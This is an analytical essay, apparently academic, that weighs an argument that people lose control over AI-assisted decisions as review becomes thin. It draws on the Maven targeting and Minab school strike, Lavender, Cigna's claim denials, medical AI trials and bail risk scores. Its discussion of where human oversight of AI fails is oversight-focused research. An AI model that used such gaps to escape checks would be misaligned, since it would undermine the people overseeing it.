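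This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. According to the paper, the required share still rises with reliability unless checking a correct output teaches exactly as much as diagnosing a failure. That is true, but the size of the rise can vary a great deal. If a correct case teaches a fifth as much as a failure, a simple extension of the formula shows the same improvement in the AI raising the required share only from about 17% to 20%. A trainee who works through a claim without help and then sees the right answer probably learns something even if the software would have got it right. Regular unaided practice therefore looks burdensome but not hopeless.

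People can also judge results without being able to do the work. Parliament can find out whether poor households are receiving their money without knowing how to process a claim. But people who judge only by results tend to discover problems late, as Wiener's factory owner did, and the results seldom show what to repair. An organisation that has kept only its ability to judge results can see that it needs a different system, but may have to ask its current supplier how to build one.

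### The cost of going back

Organisations that keep their old procedures can return to them more easily, and some processes are simple to stop. Bainbridge distinguished a plant that can shut down at low cost from an aircraft in the air, which someone has to keep flying. The power grid that Hendrycks and colleagues use as a comparison is more like the aircraft. But the comparison also weakens their conclusion, because people depend completely on the grid, and switching it off would be a disaster, yet nobody thinks the grid governs them. Dependence gives a machine control only if the machine also determines what people get from it.

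Aghion and Tirole's account of "contingent delegation" shows how dependence can still matter. An agent may start a project without approval, and the principal can stop it later at a cost *c*, which she does only if she would otherwise lose more than *c*. If stopping costs 3, she will tolerate a loss of 2 and prevent a loss of 10. If the organisation comes to rely on the system so heavily that stopping it costs 12, she will tolerate both losses. She has the same legal power to stop it as before, but no reason to use it unless she would otherwise lose more than 12.

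Even if the office has kept its skills, other people's habits can make it harder to return to human judgment. If the benefits office moves from yearly to monthly checks, landlords may begin to count on quick adjustments when a tenant's income falls, and Parliament may write monthly checks into law. To bring back human judgment, the office would then have to hire many more officers or persuade everyone else to accept yearly checks again. It could avoid some of this difficulty by keeping a paper procedure ready and testing it once a year, as hospitals test their backup generators.

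### Control over details and control over goals

A manager who approves 88% of decisions without knowing the facts has lost control over many details, though perhaps deliberately. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because such a superior could intervene in small matters but chooses not to. A manager can therefore control larger goals without controlling the details, so thin review alone does not establish the conclusion of the five-premise argument. The machine's goals also have to move away from the manager's, and she has to be unable to correct them.

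In the earlier example, the manager gets her favourite project 90% of the time while α is 0.9. If an update reduces α to 0.5 and she doesn't notice, she gets it only 55% of the time, which is worse than the 75% she got with the weaker machine. If she notices, she will check more and get back to 75%. But if she has lost so much skill that checking takes twice as much effort as it used to, she will get back only to about 62%.

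She has a fairly good chance of noticing the change. She still knows the facts in about 11 cases out of 100. The machine's proposal used to differ from her own choice in about one of those 11 cases, and after the update it differs in about five. With ten times as many proposals, she would check a tenth as large a share, but she would understand the same number of cases and would still see the disagreements increase. A large volume of decisions is therefore less dangerous than the argument suggests, as long as her remaining checks are independent of the machine and she can still tell a good project from a bad one.

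These checks would do much less to reveal a pattern across decisions, such as a ranking that keeps the same sort of claimant waiting. An officer could recheck thousands of correct proposals without noticing the pattern.

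## Evidence from military targeting

Unlike the benefits office, an army has rivals, so the premise that faster deciders gain on their rivals should hold in war if it holds anywhere. Armies also receive many machine proposals, and a wrong one can kill people before anyone corrects it. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used decision-support software called the Maven Smart System to find and rank targets, while officers kept the formal authority to approve each strike.

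### From sensor data to a strike order

Maven began in 2017 as a narrow experiment. Drone operators were collecting more footage than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted software to pick out objects that might appear only briefly (Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*). Maven now covers most of what armies call the kill chain, the steps between detecting a target and destroying it. Klare (2026) describes these steps in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, drawing mainly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

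Maven first collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into a single picture of the battlefield. Some of its tools detect, classify and track objects and people. Maven also relies on existing military records, so a site can appear as an enemy base because an analyst classified it that way years ago.

Users then turn this picture into a list of targets. They can ask for all radar stations or missile batteries, for example, and rank them by strategic importance. Since late 2024, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, has been able to help them do this. For each target, Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike it and proposes a direction of attack and munitions. The software can also estimate collateral damage, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank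 RUSI. A commander selects an option on the screen. After the strike, the system processes the damage reports and can produce a new list within minutes.

Analysts and imagery specialists supply the intelligence before the software runs. Afterwards, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders review its proposals, and launch crews fire the weapons. US Central Command (Centcom) ran the campaign. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, says humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. But RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. Officials have said who may veto a target, but not how long reviewers spent on each one or how many they rejected.

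### How fast the strikes came

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks they were steadily striking 300 to 500 a day, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Pigman cites. On 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. RUSI says the United States had never carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history.

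Officials and Palantir, the company that makes Maven, credit the software with much of this speed. Cooper said in March that AI tools sift data "in seconds" and help leaders decide faster than the enemy can react. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said a system that shortens the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Neither man published measurements to support these claims, and Karp was promoting his company's product.

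People involved in a later Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. Their account, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), covers how long the lists took to prepare, but not how long anyone spent reviewing them afterwards.

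A thousand strikes in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but the decision on each target may have taken longer, because planners had chosen many of the first day's targets before the war and several people can review different targets at the same time. Ten reviewers sharing 1,000 targets over a single 12-hour shift would have about seven minutes for each target, while a hundred reviewers working five such shifts would have six hours. The public strike figures are consistent with either arrangement, because the military has not published how many reviewers there were or when they worked.

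The slower pace later in the war may even have left less time to review each target. Once forces have used up the targets they prepared in peacetime, they have to find new ones during the fighting, and some of those move. The military has published no review times for any phase of the war, so this is unconfirmed.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military.

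Sources disagree about how many people died. Bloomberg's investigation puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities put it at 168, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Pigman reports an Iranian statement that 168 children died, which may confuse the total with the number of children. Klare gives a figure of more than 170, and RUSI nearly 200. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to this strike and another on the same day. The other strike killed 22, which implies at least 156 deaths at the school. Nobody has produced a final count, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report published by Gulf News.

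The site had stopped looking like part of a base long before the war. A wall separating it from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026.

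Targeting officials had also used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image, which would have been even older but showed the pitch. The officials may have had a poorer image, or the reported dates may be inexact.

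Staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. The officials who described the Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg said some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they did. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

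At Minab, the supplier left data quality to the military, and some of the military staff thought the software was checking it. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a responsibility gap, in which the programmers and the commanders each have only part of the required understanding. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some inside Centcom's headquarters, so a lack of contact between the company and its users can't explain the misunderstanding.

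Earlier accounts put more emphasis on human error. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. RUSI also attributes it to people who failed to keep the targeting intelligence up to date. In October, David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, told NDTV that he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI. He did not claim to have taken part in the investigation.

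These accounts mostly fit together. A person failed to update a record, a machine used the record to recommend a target, and another person approved the recommendation. Saying that a human decided identifies who had formal authority, which hardly anyone disputes, but not whether that person was in a position to decide differently.

The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible and that the attack was a war crime. It concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission found that American forces had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, had not verified it adequately, and had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk that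 the building was civilian. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The mission's report is not legally binding.

If planners chose the building because of its old classification, the error came from a neglected database. The claim about a commander complicates that explanation. If planners also thought he was inside, someone probably had a more specific reason to look at the building before the attack, and it is harder to understand how they missed a playground. Both could be true, and the Pentagon's full report might settle the matter. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that officials told Bloomberg the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but that the Pentagon had still not published it on 23 October.

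### Who made the difference

For Minab, the counterfactual test can only produce educated guesses, because the relevant files are secret and nobody can repeat the decision.

The analyst noticed the changes in 2019, so a more observant analyst would have made no difference. But the school would probably have survived if the observation had reached the main database and someone had corrected the classification. The missing connection between two record systems may therefore have mattered more than anything people or software did in the last days of February.

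Without Maven, staff preparing a list by hand would have started from the same database. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list of priorities, so they might well have chosen the site anyway. But they would have worked more slowly and could have had fewer targets ready for the first day. Someone might also have looked at a recent image while preparing the file. The software's effect on the choice of this target could therefore have been anywhere from negligible to decisive.

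Maven could also have changed the outcome by ranking the site lower, since a strike two days later might have destroyed an empty building. The school was in use when the war began, and an account that Amnesty International collected describes staff who stayed behind to get the children out. As in the benefits office, the order in which software presents cases can matter as much as a yes-or-no decision.

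The approving officer could have refused the strike, but if the file described a Revolutionary Guard facility and gave no hint of a school, most other officers would probably have approved it too. The right to refuse was of little use against an error that the file did not reveal. An officer with a current photograph and enough time to look at it would have had a much better chance of stopping the strike.

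Senior leaders shaped those conditions. The administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the units that worked to reduce civilian harm, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have revealed a problem.

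Rivalry explains this haste only in part. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, so they had a reason to hit many targets at once. But the United States chose when to start the war, and it could have spent longer checking buildings, since they would stay in place. In Bloomberg's investigation, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, similarly distinguished rushing to hit targets planned in advance from responding to an attack that leaves no time to plan.

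By the goal-based definition, the United States lost control over an operational goal at Minab if it meant to hit a military facility. The missiles hit the building that planners had selected, so the intervention worked and the failure was in sensing and deciding. No machine gained control as a result, since nothing suggests that the strike served a goal of Maven's own. The case supports the premise that people check less when they have a capable system and little time, but it is poor evidence for the conclusion that the system then governs the outcome.

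### More AI as the remedy

Centcom has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that should disqualify it. An anonymous person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for what share of bad targets they catch or how often they raise false alarms.

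Such checks could plausibly save lives. People make fatal mistakes too, as in August 2021, when an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because of a misidentification. A human team also can't inspect thousands of sites repeatedly. If comparing old and new images of one site takes half an hour, checking 13,000 sites takes 6,500 hours. Software that reliably picked out the 5% with signs of change would leave people 650 sites to check, or 325 hours of work. (The half-hour and the 5% are invented.) These checks should catch errors like the one at Minab, where the evidence was visible from space for years and was missed mainly because nobody compared it with the target file.

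Combining separate databases could help for the same reason. An officer who approves a strike can't use a warning held in an unconnected system, but a system that combines more than 150 data inputs could in principle display it. This is the best argument for decision support in targeting, and it doesn't require taking the decision away from anyone. Petraeus goes further and favours machines that make decisions under very specific criteria set by humans. But a rule to strike Revolutionary Guard facilities would not have protected a school that the database listed as such a facility.

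The new checks may also lead staff to look even less carefully at targets that Maven leaves unflagged. Before the strike, some already assumed that it would flag stale intelligence, and now that it does, they have a better reason to assume so. Centcom could measure this effect by planting files that falsely classify known schools and clinics as military sites, and removing them before they reach a launch crew. It would need to record which files the software caught and which of the rest officers caught.

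The Pentagon is also making Maven more permanent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders this year that Maven would become a "program of record", which secures its place across the military. The Pentagon barred Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but RUSI reports that disentangling Claude from defence systems involves people, assets and knowledge and is far more complex than unplugging it. Removing even one component is therefore difficult, which supports the premise that going back becomes hard. Still, officials chose to replace a supplier for their own reasons, and other companies were ready to take over. Officials can still change which system they depend on, though they would find it hard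 to do without one.

### Early Maven in Somalia

If AI makes targeting more accurate, civilian harm per strike should fall when an army introduces it, other things being equal. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for this effect in Somalia for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the American military introduced the Maven software at a base there in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before with the two years after.

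Bot Mutiny, a blog that summarises the version of the article in The Intercept, gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row follows from the first two. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths come from the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes from about 1 in 7 to a little over 1 in 5 could easily be due to chance because the numbers are so small.

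The comparison can't show that Maven caused any of this. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This lifted the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants, The Intercept (2019) reported. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Those changes alone could have led to more strikes and more deaths. They also make the comparison less clear, because the looser rules already applied during the last nine months of the "before" period. Shabibi could not separate strikes that used AI from those that did not, because the military keeps that information secret.

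Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. That fairly describes the data, but Maven could still have helped, because harm per strike might have risen further under the new rules without it. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but only someone with access to the classified records could do it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

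Early versions of the software were often unreliable. Manson reports that detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. It is unclear whether accuracy was that low in Somalia, where Maven's developers had collected much of their first training footage.

Software can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing who is in it, so a correct detection can still lead to an attack on the wrong people. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to a survivor, who lost an arm, the three men inside were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The other two died. The US military rejected his claim. Detection software also finds things that people overlook, which gives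 commanders more decisions to make and more chances to make a mistake.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known report of cursory human review in targeting is the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine. It describes Lavender, a system that marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that rate, one reviewer could get through the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days.

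This check would catch the software's mistake if it had picked out a woman, because the armed groups' fighters were men. The officer could not use it to distinguish a male fighter from a male civilian with similar data. He could therefore veto a target but had almost no way to detect the most likely kind of error. If his description is accurate, the outcome usually depended on the machine's proposal and hardly ever on the officer.

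The Israeli military rejected the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The accounts may differ partly because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did under pressure. A database that ranks people by suspicion can become a list of targets if analysts have 20 seconds for each name, even if the rules require independent review. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot inspect the records that would show how long reviews usually took.

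According to Abraham's sources, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names before it approved widespread use of the lists, and found that about 90% were correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone listed. On this account, the commanders knew roughly how often the system was wrong and chose to go ahead. They still controlled the policy, even though individual reviewers had little control over who became a target.

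## Evidence from medicine, insurance and public offices

Nobody outside the Israeli army knows how many mistakes the 20-second check of Lavender's names caught. Medical researchers can measure this kind of thing by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice in a laboratory, or by using machine support for a random half of patients and checking later who turns out to be ill. Insurers and public offices reveal much less, but internal documents, lawsuits and a few experiments show how their staff treat a machine's proposals.

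### Heart sounds and a failing machine

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers showed them a program's answer for each recording and told them the program had been 96% accurate in tests. They had edited the answers by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

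Half the physicians saw the program's answer before they listened. The other half had to give their own answer before seeing the program's, and could then revise it. Many researchers recommend this technique, called cognitive forcing, to reduce automation bias.

Accuracy with the program's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Harder recordings do not explain the drop, since the first answers of the group that classified unaided showed no significant change from block to block. There were only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong proposal meant giving the right answer. The physicians therefore overrode 58% of the wrong proposals in the last block and accepted 42%. In the first block, a physician who copied all the program's answers would have scored 90%, almost nine points above the average.

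Forming a view first showed no sign of helping. In the last block, the group that did so scored 52%, hardly better than guessing, against 65% for the group that saw the program's answer first. This gap of 12.5 points has a standard error of about 7, calculated from the published averages and spreads, so the technique may not have done harm. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the program had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

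A physician who believed the 96% had a good reason to give way. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own and her mistakes are independent of the program's. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

P(only the physician is wrong) = 0.20 × 0.96 = 0.192

P(only the program is wrong) = 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032

If the program is as good as advertised, it is right in six out of seven disagreements, so she does best to adopt its answer. By the last block the advertised figure was badly wrong, but she could discover this only from how often they disagreed. She should have expected to disagree with the program on about two of ten recordings, while a program that was always wrong would have produced about eight disagreements. If the program were as good as advertised, the chance of eight or more would be roughly 1 in 5,000.

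A run of disagreements like this shows that either the program or the physician has failed, but not which one. The physicians seem to have suspected themselves. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the program. In the group that answered first, confidence fell even though the physicians' unaided answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues treat self-doubt as a tentative explanation.

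A hospital could tell much more easily than any single doctor whether a disagreement comes from the program. If ten physicians start to disagree with the same program in the same week, the program is the likely cause. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers do this general kind of monitoring. Counting disagreements requires physicians to record their own view before they see the program's output, so that step could be worth keeping even if it doesn't help the individual physician.

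The experiment has limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students. The program's decline was fast and always came in the same order, participants had no patient to examine, and the published procedure mentions no feedback on whether an answer was right. In a short opinion piece, *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) doubts that a credit officer who approves fifty outputs a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. Neely may be right about attention, but the credit officer can eventually find out which borrowers defaulted, while the physicians had no such feedback.

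An earlier experiment found a larger effect, which experience reduced somewhat. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion with help from a supposed AI system. When its suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, though their study had only 11 experienced physicians.

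### The Swedish mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

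The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. A radiologist still read every scan, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading. For the roughly 1% of scans with the highest scores, they were told to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

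| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last two rows come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, and which are the best available measure of what screening missed.

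The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women, or about 11 women in a group of this size. The AI-supported readers found 76 more cancers at screening, so about 65 of the extra detections have not been matched by a fall in interval cancers so far. Some of these detections may mean that fewer cancers are found in the next round. Others may be of cancers that would never have made the woman ill, in which case treating her did more harm than good.

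### Why this may be sound delegation

Radiologists in the trial also relied on the machine, as the trial's designers intended. Hernström and colleagues write that they let readers see the risk scores to introduce a "beneficial bias". Readers should look harder for cancer when they know a scan is high-risk and be slower to raise an alarm when they know it is low-risk. This tendency to rely on the machine misled the heart-sound physicians, but it is useful as long as the scores are accurate.

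The readers still rejected many of the system's alarms. It put 655 scans in the highest-risk category, and they called back only 38.9% of those women, or about 255. If they had also called back the other 400, and all or nearly all of those alarms had been false, the number of healthy women called back would have risen by about half. The override rate of 61% would prove little by itself, and the trial can't show how many of the 400 had a cancer that the readers wrongly dismissed.

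A different risk is that the system gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer. Only one person then reads the scan, instead of two, and that person has just learned that it is probably normal. Invasive lobular cancers deserve watching for this reason. Screening found 31 of them in the AI-supported group and 40 in the other group, although it found more of most other types in the AI-supported group. The difference in lobular cancers could easily be chance.

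The number of people involved in these two studies is a misleading measure of human control. In the heart-sound experiment, a physician considered every case and had the final word, but the physicians were failing at their goal without knowing it. In the Swedish screening programme, people exercised control through a machine, by the goal-based definition, even though it replaced a human reader on more than nine scans in ten. The programme got closer to its goal of finding cancers early without alarming healthy women. The evidence for this came from biopsies and a cancer registry, which do not depend on the AI system or on the readers' opinion of it. People had also chosen exactly which decision to hand over, compared the result with the old arrangement, and could bring back the second reader.

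This finding applies to one version of one product, used with one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden. A screening programme that adopts the method for everyone no longer has a comparison group. If a software update makes the scores less accurate, the heart-sound result suggests that readers may not notice, and the resulting interval cancers could take up to two years to appear. Having two readers check a small random sample of low-scoring scans would give an earlier warning.

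The readers may also change as they use the system. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a gain of about 20%, compared with 29% for the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the system and come to trust it more. Chance could also explain the increase. Growing trust helps while the system is accurate, but it would make a later fault harder to catch. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, is now running the same algorithm on the comparison group's scans to find out how the scores affected the readers' judgment.

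England has started a larger test. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a three-year study of nearly 700,000 women that will examine whether most scans need only one specialist instead of two. A specialist will still see every scan.

### Doctors who ignore good advice

People can also lose accuracy by rejecting a machine that is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) gave five cardiologists 200 ultrasound scans of the heart, half from patients with severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI system identified every severe case. The cardiologists often misdiagnosed one form of the disease when they worked without the system. Using it did not improve their rate of diagnosis, although they agreed with one another more, worked faster and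 referred patients for more tests. Two of the five researchers list Echo IQ, which sells such software, as their affiliation, so they had little reason to play down its benefit.

Mahdavi (2026) also found that cardiologists rejected the tool's advice at high and uneven rates, mostly explaining that it could not take account of a patient's history and other illnesses. That is a legitimate reason to disagree, since the doctor then has information the tool lacks. Other doctors do not receive the advice at all. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports a large British trial of an AI stethoscope in which diagnoses of heart failure did not rise significantly overall, mainly because many doctors did not use the device consistently.

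These studies count against the simple prediction that people will follow any machine that sounds competent. The doctors in them could still work the old way, and they did. That option may disappear where AI writes the report and the doctor only corrects it. According to Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, AI-drafted heart-ultrasound reports might roughly halve reading time. In one trial of such reports, the cardiologists who checked the drafts could not tell which ones a person had written, and the AI drafts were no worse than the human ones within the trial's allowed margin. But reviewers who can't recognise an AI draft can't give it the extra scrutiny that its typical mistakes might need.

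### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

American health insurers may refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review such refusals first. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that rate, all 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes for each file would have taken 25,000 hours. Former employees cited by Consumer Action (2023) said that an algorithm flagged claims in which the diagnosis did not match the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it, and that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' records. The average therefore does not mean that a doctor looked at every file for a second. One company doctor said it took "all of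 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," as The Hospitalist reports.

Cigna disputed this account. It said the software was not AI and only sorted claims by matching codes, to pay doctors faster for common, cheap procedures. It also said nobody went without care because the checks took place after treatment. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Cigna denied that the algorithm rejected claims without review. The publication also reports that Debbie Day, a former medical director, later alleged that Cigna tracked how long its doctors took and used their speed to decide raises and bonuses. Cigna said the scores did not track individual doctors.

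If the former employees are right, replacing one doctor with another would have changed almost nothing, while changing the list of accepted tests would have changed thousands of outcomes. Cigna, which wrote the list, had effective control, and the doctors had only formal authority. The software applied a simple rule that the company had chosen and could rewrite, so it would be misleading to call this a transfer of power to machines. The episode shows that a firm can reduce a legally required human review to a signature without advanced technology, simply to save money.

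Cigna also had little reason to look for mistakes. A patient whose unusual history justified the test would have to appeal, and former employees said the company knew that many people would pay instead, because the bills were typically a few hundred dollars. Cigna's system depended on complaints to reveal mistakes, whereas a cancer registry records a missed tumour even if the patient never complains.

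Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told The Hospitalist that they would probably find the case hard to win. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of it to go ahead. The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that Cigna could not reasonably read this as permission for an algorithm to decide. At that stage a judge considers the legal argument and assumes that the patients' account of the facts is true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors worked.

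Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any denial based on medical necessity, and has barred insurers from leaving that decision to AI. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Neither law sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of errors that the reviewers must catch. Federal law also exempts many self-funded employer health plans from state insurance rules.

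### Judges and risk scores

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone after an arrest. One such score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that a person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and comes with a recommendation on bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers calculated the score in every case but showed it to the judge in only a random half. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases and found that showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards.

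*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a further analysis of the trial, compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations. The decisions differed from the recommendations in about 24% of cases where the judge saw them and about 30% of cases where the judge did not. The judge therefore agreed with the tool about 76% of the time after seeing its recommendation and about 70% of the time without seeing it, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

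It is hard to measure whether the decisions got better, because nobody can observe what a person held on cash bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment helps because the two halves should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Suppose each half has 1,000 people, and the judge released 600 who then stayed out of trouble in the first half and 620 in the second. The judge must then have been needlessly strict with about 20 fewer people in the second half, though we can't say which ones. Using this kind of comparison, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following the tool automatically would have made them worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people than the judge did.

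In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges in a large American city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it did not have.

The two findings are compatible. Dane County's trial involved only one judge, who may have been a good one, and its result depends on how strict the recommendations were. A tool can rank people accurately by risk and still make poor recommendations if its threshold for cash bail is set too low. Officials who set that threshold are deciding how many people a court may hold to prevent one crime. Judges who override a recommendation may disagree with that decision rather than with the estimate of risk.

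### A faulty score in child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the family's risk, and then decide whether to investigate. For a time after the tool's launch in 2016, a technical fault gave it some incorrect data, so some of the scores shown were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

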